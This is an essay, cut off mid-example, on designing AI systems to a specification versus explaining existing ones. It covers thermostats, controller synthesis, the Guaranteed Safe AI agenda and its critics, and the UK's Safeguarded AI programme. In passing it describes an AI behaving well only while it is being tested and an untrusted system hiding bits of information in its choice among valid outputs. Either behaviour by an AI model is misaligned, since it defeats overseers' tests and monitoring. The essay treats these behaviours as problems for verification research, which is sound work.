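# Synthesis and analysis in alignment research: designing systems to a specification versus explaining systems that exist

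## What separates designing, checking and explaining

Synthesis and analysis are two kinds of problem that arise with any complicated system. In synthesis, the task is to find a system that meets a specification, which is a statement of what the system must and must not do. In analysis, the system already exists, and the task is to find out whether it meets a specification or how it works. An engineer designing a bridge for a given load has a synthesis problem. An inspector checking whether an old bridge can still bear that load has an analysis problem, and so does a biologist studying how a cell divides.

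The distinction matters in AI alignment, the field of research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Most current AI systems are built on a *model*, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. In *training*, programmers choose how to score the model's output, and a computer sets the parameters by adjusting them little by little, over huge amounts of data, to improve the score. A trained model may write working software or prove a theorem, but its developers have no blueprint showing how it does so. Some alignment researchers therefore try to explain the models that exist. Others would rather build systems to a specification from the start, partly because they believe building is easier than explaining.

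Researchers disagree about what the specification should be. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *Position* that alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word has to settle what should be aligned, and to what. They find three answers in the research literature. The first is that an aligned system reliably does the task its developers set. The second is that its use does not create or worsen harmful social trends. The third, which is the oldest use of the term, is that highly capable future systems should not work toward outcomes that people would reject, such as taking control. These aims can conflict. Reducing made-up facts in a model's answers is clear progress on the first, but a researcher worried about takeover may object that the same work makes the model more capable. The aims also concern different things. Developers can measure how well a model does a task, but what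 a system is ultimately working toward may not show in its behaviour, especially if the system has a reason to hide it. Checking a specification of that kind may first require explaining some of what happens inside the system.

### One notation for the three problems

For designing and checking, Seshia (2012), in *Sciduction*, gives a compact notation from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about systems. Let S be a system, E a model of its surroundings, and φ a specification. Write S‖E for the system running in those surroundings, and S‖E ⊨ φ for the statement that it then meets φ. With one addition, the problems are these:

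- Synthesis: given E and φ, find an S such that S‖E ⊨ φ.
- Verification, or checking: given S, E and φ, decide whether S‖E ⊨ φ.
- Explanation: given S, find a description D that is simpler than S and agrees with it, including when someone alters the parts of S.

The definition of synthesis leaves open how to find S. Engineers can build it from parts they understand, or a computer can score many candidates and keep the best, as in training. Sometimes no S can meet the specification. Seshia describes synthesis as a game between S and its surroundings, E, in which S must have a strategy that wins whatever E does. If such a strategy exists, the specification is *realizable* in those surroundings.

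An explanation of a system S is a simpler description D that correctly predicts what S will do when it is altered. Let I be a set of alterations, such as cutting a wire, holding a reading fixed or replacing a part. Each alteration i in I produces an altered system S_i, and D should yield a prediction D_i of what S_i will do. D agrees with S if every prediction is right to within a stated error. Without the alterations, a complete log of past behaviour would count as an explanation, and so would any other machine that happened to behave alike. Somebody has to choose I, the permitted error and the measure of simplicity, and two careful people may choose differently. The search for an explanation may also fail. S is a perfectly faithful description of itself, but it is no simpler than itself, and for some systems every much simpler description may be wrong somewhere that matters.

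Designing and checking are closer to each other than the definitions suggest. Seshia notes that synthesis programs use verifiers, at least to confirm that their output is correct. Verification often requires an intermediate object, such as an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start and that no step of the system can break. Finding one is a small synthesis problem. Designing is still usually harder for a computer. Seshia gives an example from electronics, where industry routinely checks whether two circuits compute the same function, but finding a circuit built from a fixed stock of components belongs to a harder class of problems and succeeds only in very limited settings. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) applies the letters S, E and φ to AI systems without change. Writing down E and φ is harder when the AI system deals with people, and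 Seshia found that specifications are rarely complete even for industrial hardware and software.

### A thermostat, designed, checked and explained

A heated room, a standard example from Thomas Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, is simple enough to illustrate all of this with numbers. The temperature x falls at a rate of 0.1x per unit of time while the heater is off. While the heater is on, x changes at a rate of 5 − 0.1x, which pushes it toward 50 degrees. These two equations are E, and φ is the requirement that the temperature, starting from 20 degrees, always stays between 18 and 22.

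The designer needs a rule for switching the heater. The obvious one turns it on when the temperature drops to a and off when it rises to b. Any pair with 18 ≤ a < b ≤ 22 will do, because within this range the room always cools with the heater off and always warms with it on. The designer can complete the task by picking 19 and 21 and attaching that one-line argument. A proof that no rule works would also complete it. With a weaker heater that changes the temperature at a rate of, for example, 1.5 − 0.1x, the room would cool toward 15 degrees under any switching rule, and φ would not be realizable.

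Real devices react late, which narrows the designer's choice of thresholds. *DesCert* (2022), a work on designing software so that regulators can certify it, illustrates this with a thermostat. If the device samples the temperature twice a second and each message takes a tenth of a second, the heater can respond more than 0.7 seconds after the temperature crosses a threshold. The designer can compensate by moving both thresholds inward by a margin. In Henzinger's room, a delay of a tenth of a time unit would let the temperature fall from 18 to about 17.8 before the heat came on, so the lower threshold a has to be at least 18.19 and the upper threshold b at most 21.71.

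A computer can also do the designing. In *Low-Complexity Quantized Switching Controllers using Approximate Bisimulation* (2012), the task is to keep two rooms between 20 and 22 degrees when it is 10 degrees outside. The method replaces the equations for the rooms' temperatures with a simplified model that is accurate to within a quarter of a degree. It then computes a controller that keeps the temperatures in the simplified model between 20.25 and 21.75 degrees. A theorem guarantees that the controller will keep the temperatures in the original equations between 20 and 22, so it is correct by construction to the extent that those equations describe the rooms.

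Now suppose the thermostat exists and someone has to check it. In Henzinger's version, the switching points aren't fixed. The heater may come on anywhere between 19 and 18 degrees and go off anywhere between 21 and 22. This design meets φ, because the temperature can fall no further than 18 before the heater must start and rise no further than 22 before it must stop. If the requirement were 19 to 21 degrees, the design would fail, and a complete answer would include a *counterexample*, a run of the system that breaks the rule. For example, the design permits the room to cool from 20 to 18.5 before the heater comes on. *HyLTL* (2013) treats a very similar thermostat and supplies a formal language for such requirements, including ones about order in time, such as that the heater, once on, must eventually go off. Design and checking can also share one model. *Parametric Systems* (2019) uses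 letters instead of numbers for a heater's switching temperature and safe limits, so the same reasoning can test one choice of values or derive conditions on all the safe ones.

An explainer starts with a system that already exists. Suppose someone finds an unlabelled box on the wall of such a room, wired to the heater, and records the temperature for a week. It swings between 19 and 21 degrees. At least two descriptions fit this record. The more natural one, D₁, is that the box switches the heater on when its sensor reads 19 and off when it reads 21. The other, D₂, is that the box is a plain timer with no sensor. In this room, cooling from 21 to 19 takes about 1.00 time units and warming back up takes about 0.67, so a timer with those two settings produces exactly the same curve if the room starts at 21 degrees. If the room starts at 20, the timer still keeps it between 18 and 22 and settles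 into the same swing, so D₂ meets φ too.

Telling D₁ from D₂ requires changing something, because both fit everything the box does while the room stays as it is. One test is to warm the box with a hand, which makes the heater cut out if D₁ is true and has no effect if D₂ is true. Another is to open a window so that heat escapes twice as fast. A sensor-driven box still holds the room between 19 and 21 degrees, while with the timer the room drops to around 10. The explanation is finished when one short description still fits after changes like these and its rivals do not.

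Looking inside a system helps explain it, but a list of its parts can mislead. JuliaReach's *Clocked thermostat*, an example from a software package for analysing such systems, models a clock alongside the temperature. The switching conditions test only the temperature, so the heater would behave the same if the clock stopped, but someone who saw the clock might well guess that it runs the heater.

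### Freedom for the designer, a defect for the explainer

The sensor and the timer both solve the designer's problem, as does any pair of thresholds between 18 and 22. Having many solutions helps the designer, who can choose the cheapest or the easiest to check without learning what the others are. The explainer's work is not done while the evidence fits both D₁ and D₂, because at most one of them is true of the box on the wall. In mathematics, a problem with more than one solution is one kind of ill-posed problem.

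The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon built a theory of design on the same observation. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) wrote that engineering is concerned with synthesis and science with analysis, and that engineers are interested in how things ought to be to serve a goal. He described every artifact as a relation between its purpose, its own structure (the "inner environment") and the surroundings in which it works (the "outer environment"). These closely match φ, S and E. In Phoenix a sundial meets its purpose of telling time, but in the Arctic winter it fails, and a clock for finding longitude on a pitching ship needs delicate properties that a mantelpiece clock does not. Stating a purpose does not by itself produce a design. The goal of a "means for scratching diamonds" stays unmet until someone finds a material hard enough.

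A design problem with one solution usually has others. Simon's example is a device that counts to a thousand, which can be built from a ratchet wheel with a notch at every twenty minutes of arc or from ten electrical switches wired to represent binary numbers. An engineer chooses between them on cost. Someone who sees only the count going up cannot tell which mechanism the device uses.

Simon drew a more hopeful conclusion from this. He argued that if a system is well adapted to its purpose, one can often predict its behavior from that purpose and its surroundings, with hardly any knowledge of its structure. Economists, for example, predict how a firm will change its prices after a sales tax without studying how the firm makes decisions. Such predictions are useful, but they are not explanations in the sense defined above, since they do not cover what happens when a part changes. They also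 assume that the system is adapted to the purpose one has in mind, which is often in doubt for a trained AI model. Simon recognized the limit too, noting that a motor's behavior reflects only what its operators require of it until strain begins to reveal how it is built. Overloading a bridge reveals its structure in the same way, as the open window does for the thermostat.

The contrast needs two qualifications. First, accepting any design that satisfies φ is only as safe as φ is complete. Thresholds of 19.99 and 20.01 degrees meet the requirement, but they will wear out the heater by switching it a hundred times as often as thresholds of 19 and 21. φ allows this because nobody thought to limit switching. A computer search will find such solutions more readily than an engineer with habits and common sense. Second, several descriptions of a system can be true together. "It switches at 19 and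 21 degrees" and an account of the circuit that does the switching describe one device at two levels of detail. Multiple descriptions are a problem only where they give different predictions about what some change to the device would do.

### Three distinctions that look similar

Two of Simon's examples show that a system can be explained by theory alone and that designing one can depend on experiment. The Dutch physicist Simon Stevin explained the law of the inclined plane without an experiment. He imagined a closed chain of balls draped over a wedge, observed that it cannot turn forever by itself, and worked out from this how the weights on the two slopes must balance. The designers of computer time-sharing, which let many people use one machine at once, had to experiment. There was too little theory to guide them, and most of their predictions about performance were badly wrong. By Simon's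 account, they had to build the systems, watch how they behaved, and improve them in stages.

Forward and reverse engineering can both serve explanation, so they don't correspond to designing and explaining either. *From Bricks to Brains* (Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson, 2010) describes both as ways to study the mind. In reverse engineering, researchers observe what a system does and infer the parts that produce its behavior, while in forward engineering they choose simple parts, build something from them and see what it does. One example of forward engineering is a robot that Barbara Webb and her colleagues built to study how a female cricket finds a singing male. Many biologists assumed that the cricket needs one mechanism to locate the song and another to recognize it. Webb's robot had a circuit of only four artificial neurons, designed just to turn it toward the sound, but it still behaved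 as though it recognized songs. It did worse when the rhythm was off, and it could choose between two singers.

The result shows that the behaviour does not prove a separate recognizer. It does not show that crickets use four neurons, since they may solve the problem differently from the robot. Dawson and colleagues warn that synthesis in their sense "is not design". One of their students repeatedly tried to make one robot follow another, grew frustrated, and overlooked the more interesting behaviour her machines produced. In the terms used here, she had a φ and her teachers wanted a D. Dawson and colleagues also quote the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's reason for thinking that building is easier, which is that someone who invents a mechanism can follow its consequences directly, while someone who studies a finished one has to search for how it works. That may well be right about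 small robots whose builder knows every part.

The third source of confusion is that the ancient Greek geometers also spoke of analysis and synthesis. The best-known account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analysis* quotes at length, comes from Pappus of Alexandria, who wrote around 300 AD. In analysis, by his account, the geometer supposes that the thing sought is already done and asks what it would result from, step by step, until the reasoning arrives at something already known. Synthesis reverses these steps to carry out the construction or the proof. For example, to draw an equilateral triangle on a given line AB, the geometer first supposes that it is already drawn, with its third corner at C. C is as far from A as B is, so it lies on the circle around A that passes through B. By the same reasoning, it lies on the circle around B that passes through A. The analysis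 ends there, because the geometer already knows how to draw circles. The synthesis is to draw the two circles, mark a point where they cross, and join it to A and B.

What Pappus called analysis is here the thinking half of what engineers call synthesis, because it works back from a wanted result to a way of getting it. Aristotle had compared the geometer's method to ordinary deliberation, in which a person works back from an end to something they know how to do. Pappus also allowed for specifications that nothing can meet, writing that if the backward reasoning arrives at something impossible, the problem is impossible too. A closer precursor of the modern distinction comes from Proclus, a fifth-century philosopher whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Conceptions of Analysis* also quotes. Proclus separated problems, in which the geometer constructs something that did not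 exist before, from theorems, in which the geometer shows that something has or lacks a property. The two go together because every construction needs a proof that the figure is what the task required, and designers and verifiers still divide the work into constructing and proving.

### Repair as a test case

Repair seems to involve both analysis and synthesis, because the system already exists and someone wants it to be different. Suppose a reading of 17 degrees shows that the room with the 19-and-21 thermostat no longer meets φ. Finding this is verification, and the reading is the counterexample. The cause could be a sensor that reads two degrees too high, so that the room now swings between 17 and 19. It could be a worn heater that can no longer warm the room past 17. Or it could be an open window that lets heat escape three times as fast as before, so that the room settles just below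 17 even with the heater always on.

Each of these explanations calls for a different design. Raising both thresholds by two degrees or installing a new thermostat fixes the problem if the sensor is faulty, but not if the heater is worn or a window is open. The owner can tell a faulty sensor from the other two causes by watching whether the heater ever goes off, because with a worn heater or an open window it never does. Telling those two apart takes another check, but an owner willing to buy a much stronger heater can skip it, since that would fix the problem in either case. Repair therefore involves a check, an explanation and a design, and the design determines how detailed the explanation must be. The owner doesn't need to distinguish between two possible causes if the same change would fix both.

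People can also adjust a system without explaining what went wrong. The owner can turn the dial up until the room feels right. Similarly, when a model behaves badly, AI developers often train it further until the bad behaviour no longer turns up in tests. They go from a failed check to a new system without describing the cause. This works if the tests cover everything that matters. If they don't, the training may have removed the cause or only stopped the behaviour under test conditions, and the test results look the same either way.

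## Controller synthesis and guaranteed safe AI

A controller is the part of a machine that determines what the machine does next, such as the thermostat that switches a heater on and off. Control engineers have computed controllers from specifications for more than sixty years, so their field has one of the longest records of practical work on synthesis. Some of their procedures find the controller that does best on a chosen measure of performance, while others find one that follows a rule however its environment behaves. A group of AI researchers now hopes to give powerful AI systems the same kind of guarantee.

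### The cheapest way to correct an error

Suppose a ship is x metres off course. At each step the autopilot picks a correction u, and the next error is x + u. Each step adds a penalty of x² + u², where x² is the penalty for being off course and u² is the penalty for using the rudder. The task is to pick corrections that minimize the total penalty over all future steps. Engineers call this a linear-quadratic problem because the error follows a linear rule and the penalty is a sum of squares.

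To solve it, suppose that the lowest total cost starting from an error x is px², for some unknown number p. The best correction u then minimizes x² + u² + p(x + u)², which is the cost of the present step plus the lowest cost from wherever the ship ends up. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −(p/(1 + p))x. Putting this back into the cost gives p = 1 + p/(1 + p), the one-variable case of the Riccati equation. It simplifies to p² = p + 1, whose positive solution is about 1.618. The factor p/(1 + p), called the gain, is then 0.618, so each step removes 61.8% of the error. An error of 10 metres shrinks to 3.82, then 1.46, then 0.56, at a total cost of 161.8, compared with 200 for correcting the whole error at once.

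A few lines of algebra were enough to find the best of infinitely many controllers and prove that it is the best. With hundreds of variables, the algebra uses matrices and a computer does the arithmetic, but the reasoning is the same.

The proof covers the model, and real machines differ from their models. This autopilot happens to tolerate large differences in rudder strength. If the rudder is k times as strong as the model assumes, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.618k, so the error still shrinks toward zero for any k up to about 3.2. Michael Safonov and Michael Athans proved in 1977 that optimal controllers generally have similarly wide margins if they can measure every variable. But most real controllers measure only some of the variables, with noise, and estimate the rest.

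John Doyle asked in 1978 what margins are guaranteed in that case, and answered in a three-word abstract, "There are none." In his example, the controller measures one of two variables. If the weight on errors and the assumed strength of the disturbances are both 60, in his units, a motor just over 1% stronger than in the model makes the errors grow without limit. Larger values make the margin even smaller. The controller is optimal for its E, the model of the surroundings, but useless for another E that hardly any engineer could distinguish from it. In the following years, Doyle and other control theorists included the tolerance in the specification and designed controllers that work for a whole family of models.

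### Playing against the surroundings

To design a controller for a family of models, we treat its environment as an opponent that may pick any model in the family. For example, suppose the water level in a tank must stay between 1 and 4 units. At each step, the controller opens a valve to let out a whole number of units, and then 0, 1 or 2 units flow in. The controller must set the outflow before it can measure the inflow.

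If the valve can release up to 2 units, every safe level has a safe move. The level after the outflow must be 1 or 2, because an inflow of up to 2 units then leaves it between 1 and 4. So at level 1 the controller must release nothing, and at level 4 it must release 2 units. These rules define a complete controller, and they leave the designer a choice of two safe moves at levels 2 and 3.

Now suppose the valve can release at most 1 unit. A computer can settle the matter by repeatedly striking out the levels from which the controller cannot force safety:

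- Level 4 goes in the first round, because after the largest outflow an inflow of 2 brings the tank to 5.
- Level 3 goes next. Its only hope was to release 1 unit, and an inflow of 2 would then take it to level 4, which is already out.
- Levels 1 and 2 go together in the third round. Three different inflows lead to three different levels, and only two levels remain.

Nothing is left, so the specification is unrealizable, meaning no controller of any design can meet it. The round in which a level is removed is also the number of steps in which the surroundings can force a violation from that level: one from level 4, two from level 3, and three from levels 1 and 2.

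The designer's assumptions about the surroundings can reverse the answer. If at most 1 unit ever flows in, the weaker valve is enough at every level. The order of moves also matters. Suppose the valve releases up to 2 units and the tank must stay at level 1 or 2. A controller that moves first cannot guarantee that the level stays in this range, but one that sees the inflow first can release the same amount and keep the level constant.

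### What designing costs compared with checking

Alonzo Church posed the general form of this problem in 1957. Given a logical requirement that relates a circuit's outputs to its inputs over unlimited time, the task is to find a circuit that meets the requirement or show that none exists. J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved it in 1969 by treating it as a game between the circuit and its environment. They proved that for a broad class of requirements, one side always has a winning strategy that needs only finite memory, and that a procedure can find it. The procedure was impractical because its running time can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials as requirements get longer.

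Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that deciding whether a requirement is realizable is 2EXPTIME-complete for a more practical language, linear temporal logic, which expresses requirements about order in time, such as "every request eventually gets a reply". The time needed can therefore grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a requirement of length n. For n = 5 that is about 4 billion, and for n = 6 it is about 18 billion billion. Checking an existing system against such a requirement is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows only like a power of n. In practice, the checking time is proportional to the size of the system times a factor that can grow exponentially with the length of the requirement.

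Designing is therefore harder than checking in the worst case, as mathematicians have proved for this logic. One reason is that for some short requirements, even the smallest system that works is doubly exponential in the length of the requirement. A checker would need a very long time just to read such a system. Another reason is that the system must act before it knows the opponent's later moves. Suppose a lamp must be lit now exactly when someone will press a button a minute from now. Given a recording of a day's presses, one could work out the correct pattern of light, but no device can produce that pattern as the day goes on.

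Engineers get around the worst case by writing simpler requirements. In 2006 Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar described a fragment of the logic called generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). A GR(1) specification has rules for the starting state and for each step, plus a single requirement that if the surroundings keep doing certain things again and again, the system must keep doing certain others. Synthesis time then grows with the cube of the number of states. It can still be long, because each extra on-off signal doubles the number of states, and twenty signals give about a million.

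GR(1) was expressive enough to specify an industrial component, the arbiter for ARM's AMBA bus. Many chips use this bus, in which several parts of the chip share one set of wires and the arbiter decides which part can use them at a given time. In 2007 Roderick Bloem and colleagues translated ARM's English-language standard into a formal specification and had a computer synthesize the arbiter from it. They had to add assumptions about the attached parts, such as that a part holding the bus eventually releases it, because otherwise no arbiter could guarantee the other parts fair access. The circuits were correct by construction, but they were much larger than an engineer's hand-written arbiter and grew faster as more parts were attached.

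The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X shows why a computed controller may still need checking. Developers working for the US Federal Aviation Administration modelled encounters between aircraft as a random process and assigned a penalty to collisions and a smaller one to needless alarms. A computer then worked backward to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in every situation, much as in the ship example, and produced a large table of instructions such as "climb" or "do not descend". In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues worked out from which positions and speeds each instruction keeps two aircraft apart, and proved the result with a theorem prover. They compared this result with a version of the actual table and found situations in which the table's advice did not rule out a collision.

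The optimizer had correctly minimized an average cost under assumed probabilities, while the checkers tested the worst case under their own assumptions. The designers and the checkers could both state their models precisely because an encounter between two aircraft involves a few positions, speeds and accelerations.

### Guaranteed safe AI in the same notation

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to bring this kind of assurance to AI systems in general. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Sanjit Seshia, whose notation appears in the previous section. Under the paper's Definition 3.1, a guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee that three components together produce. The *world model* (E) describes how the system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* (φ) describes which effects are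 acceptable. The *verifier* establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The definition also sets a condition for each component. The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier's guarantee may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or a proof that the system approaches safe behaviour as it gets more data or computing time. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, should *overapproximate* the world, which means allowing for everything that could happen and perhaps more. For example, a tank model with inflows from 0 to 2 overapproximates a real pipe that never delivers more than 1.5.

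The definition does not restrict how S, the AI system, is produced. Developers may train it in the usual way without being able to explain how it works, as long as the verifier can show that it, or each output it gives, meets the specification. The proposal is therefore a synthesis agenda in which the difficult design work goes into E and φ, while S can be found by search.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models and specifications by how much safety each would bring if it worked. The lowest level for world models is having none. Higher levels include, in ascending order, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, models that human experts have fully audited, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The top level also has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications range from the impressions of human judges to a complete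 formal account of everything people want.

They argue against relying on tests because a test can find a failure but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safety measures within a day. A system that could recognize a test might also behave well only while being tested. Engineers in other fields face less of this problem because they have theory to extrapolate from. The paper gives the example of bridge failures, which became much rarer once civil engineers had such theory.

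### Whether the world fits in a model

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and that no engineered physical system comes with the kind of guarantee that proponents of guaranteed safe AI want. Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software had no internal bugs of certain kinds, but this proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about four fifths of that risk.

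Guarantees look even harder to obtain in biology. The proponents suggest that a machine for making DNA could come with a proof that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. Dickson replies that predicting what an unfamiliar virus does to a person would require simulating a whole human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a cell far simpler than a human one, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect simulator, somebody would have to measure the starting state. When researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimated that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

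Defenders answered that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than theirs. A commenter on the post pointed out that a DNA synthesizer could provably refuse to make pathogens on a given list, which requires no model of the human body. This guarantee is useful, but its φ is narrower because a new pathogen would not be on the list. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who later joined the UK programme described below, objected to Dickson's statement that proponents promise failure rates of zero, since the specification can allow a small probability of harm.

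The reliability of such a probability depends on the world model. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model may be wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a proof that covers 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37% if ε is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if ε is one in a million. The calculation is sound, but it requires knowing ε, and it is hard to see how anyone could know ε for a model of a society or an economy.

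Dalrymple and colleagues give two more general replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They first argue that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. That is true, but it is a better reason to write assumptions down than to call the result a guarantee. They also argue that an AI system can seize control only if it can plan reliably, so any world in which AI is that dangerous must be predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a system with a harmful plan only has to predict well along the one path it chooses, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do.

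Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the position paper, defended the modelling premise from physics in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Omohundro argued that physicists have equations that account for everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in those equations and in experiments. Another commenter doubted that this helps, arguing that someone who knew only the fundamental equations could not work out how water freezes under pressure, because scientists get from one level of description to the next by measuring. A third participant replied that a large enough computer would get the freezing point right. Both can be correct, but a designer who needs a proof this decade does not have such a computer. The position paper concedes that physics alone cannot show whether a molecule is toxic, since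 that depends on facts about human cells.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the world model contain a set of possible behaviours for each person instead of a prediction. The verifier would have to prove the specification for all of them, just as the tank's controller has to cope with every inflow. If the set is too wide, this becomes impossible. The tank's valve releases at most 1 unit, so a controller exists if the real inflow never exceeds 1, but a cautious modeller who allows for 2 will find that the specification is unrealizable. A model of human behaviour that is wide enough to be safe may rule out every useful AI system in the same way. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to critics by a co-author of the position paper, one commenter called the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible". Another asked how anyone would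 produce one for human psychology. The published answers so far are proposals for research.

### Writing down harm, and knowing what the proof is about

Even with a good world model, someone must still write the specification φ. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on a great many facts about the person who receives it. φ could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this means reading beliefs out of a trained network, which is an explanation problem. The agenda can avoid explaining the system S only if φ is solely about outcomes.

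Software poses a similar difficulty. A participant in the discussion with Omohundro noted that programmers can prove that their own program has no exploitable memory errors, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. Proving that the program will not harm *other* software is harder, because an ordinary series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet, and the proof would need to cover every such server. Omohundro answered that the proofs were meant only to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, not to show that an AI system behaves well. The critic accepted this as a useful supplement to alignment but observed that a hostile AI system could build its own infrastructure.

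Omohundro's strongest point is that engineers can choose designs whose safety they can prove, even though no procedure can verify every possible program. This freedom gives designers an advantage over people explaining existing systems. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark described an attempt to gain the same advantage for trained networks, which Tegmark called a toy example. Tegmark's group trained a network to add numbers, used an automated method to turn what it had learned into ordinary program code, and proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly.

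The freedom to choose among valid outputs becomes a risk when the designer is an untrusted AI system. If eight outputs meet the specification, the system can hide three bits of information in its choice of one. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple discussed asking only for unique answers, with extra rules to break every tie, so that a confined system has no choice left to exploit. The show's notes give Dalrymple's estimate that 5 to 12% of economic output could eventually rest on tasks of this kind. That would be a very large market, but it would still leave most work to systems without such proofs. Hatfield-Dodds had already argued that verified tools are welcome but cannot compete with generally capable AI, and so cannot replace work on making such AI safe.

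A valid proof must also describe the machine actually in use. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that the DNA synthesizer on the bench matches the one in the proof down to its wiring, or how a person using a chatbot over the internet would know which model is answering. Continuous inspection could help, but AI companies might refuse it, and it would create security risks. Proponents have largely accepted that matching the proof to the machine is a problem, and Nora Ammann, who now directs the UK programme, lists it among the open problems in the programme's current plan.

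Dickson also predicted that AI would help with finding proofs but much less with modelling and specification. In a 2026 letter, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann reports that AI agents are making rapid progress in proving software correct, but says it is still hard to get the specifications and assumptions right for a real system. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk comes from E and φ.

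### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed its aims

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. In ARIA's (2024) plan, a "gatekeeper" AI would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to keep other AI agents within agreed limits, for example while they balanced an electricity grid or planned clinical trials. Dalrymple hoped for the level of assurance expected of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme was meant to show that the method worked and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

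One part of the programme would create mathematical tools, another would spend £18 million on training AI to use them, and a third would test the results in industry. By April 2025 nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Power grid operators are one example of who in industry might want this work. Learning algorithms could coordinate large numbers of small devices on a grid, but operators have not adopted them because they come without safety guarantees, as the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex Safeguarded AI Agents for Grid Edge Flexibility* explains.

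ARIA cancelled the training part in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon be able to do the work the £18 million was meant to fund. ARIA moved the money to the tools, then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than an open chat service, on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the speed of progress had falsified that hypothesis.

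The programme also dropped its political aim. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will focus instead on making society more resilient. In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple, by then a technical adviser, no longer expected the world to coordinate on using AI safely. Dalrymple also said that the programme treats an AI system like uranium, keeping it in a containment vessel and letting out only products that come with proofs, and does not try to prove that the system itself is safe.

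The products are now mainly software. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA attributes the move to cybersecurity to the pace of AI and the urgent need to defend against AI-assisted attacks, and does not present it as a concession to critics. Still, the objection about world models is weakest in cybersecurity, because a program's surroundings are largely other programs and hardware that engineers can describe exactly. Machine-checked software also has a record of success, which a gatekeeper for a national grid does not.

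The programme has so far produced mostly theory and early software. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, meant to define together a common mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs. In the interview, Dalrymple described a thesis of several hundred pages on this language, due in September 2026, and an early version of Kolm, a database in which many AI agents can store and combine proofs. Usable tools are due by the end of 2027, when the programme finishes. An applied team working on the supply of medicines has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the supply chain.

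Under the revised plan, the programme depends on the AI systems it was once meant to guard. Ammann assumes that AI agents can do much of the work of writing models and proofs without being trusted blindly. But Ammann leaves open how much they can contribute, which depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

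## Program synthesis and machine-checked software

In program synthesis, a computer receives a specification and writes a program that meets it. Programmers have also proved that some large programs written by hand meet their specifications. AI systems have recently greatly reduced the effort needed for both kinds of work. Software is therefore a good place to see which difficulties remain once designing and checking take little effort.

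### A proposer and a checker

Many synthesis tools have two parts. A proposer looks for a program that is correct on a short list of example inputs, and a checker looks for any input on which that program violates the specification. If the checker finds such a counterexample, the tool adds it to the list and the proposer tries again. Otherwise, the program is finished. Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues, including Seshia, described this method in 2006 under the name counterexample-guided inductive synthesis and used it to complete programs in which a programmer had left holes.

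For example, suppose the task is to find whole numbers a and b such that 2x + 1 ≤ ax + b ≤ 2x + 3 for every whole number x from 0 to 10. The program is the formula ax + b, and a and b are its holes. The search might go like this:

- The list starts with the single input x = 0, which requires b to be 1, 2 or 3. The proposer tries a = 0 and b = 1.
- The checker finds that this program returns 1 at x = 10, where the specification demands 21 to 23. It adds x = 10 to the list.
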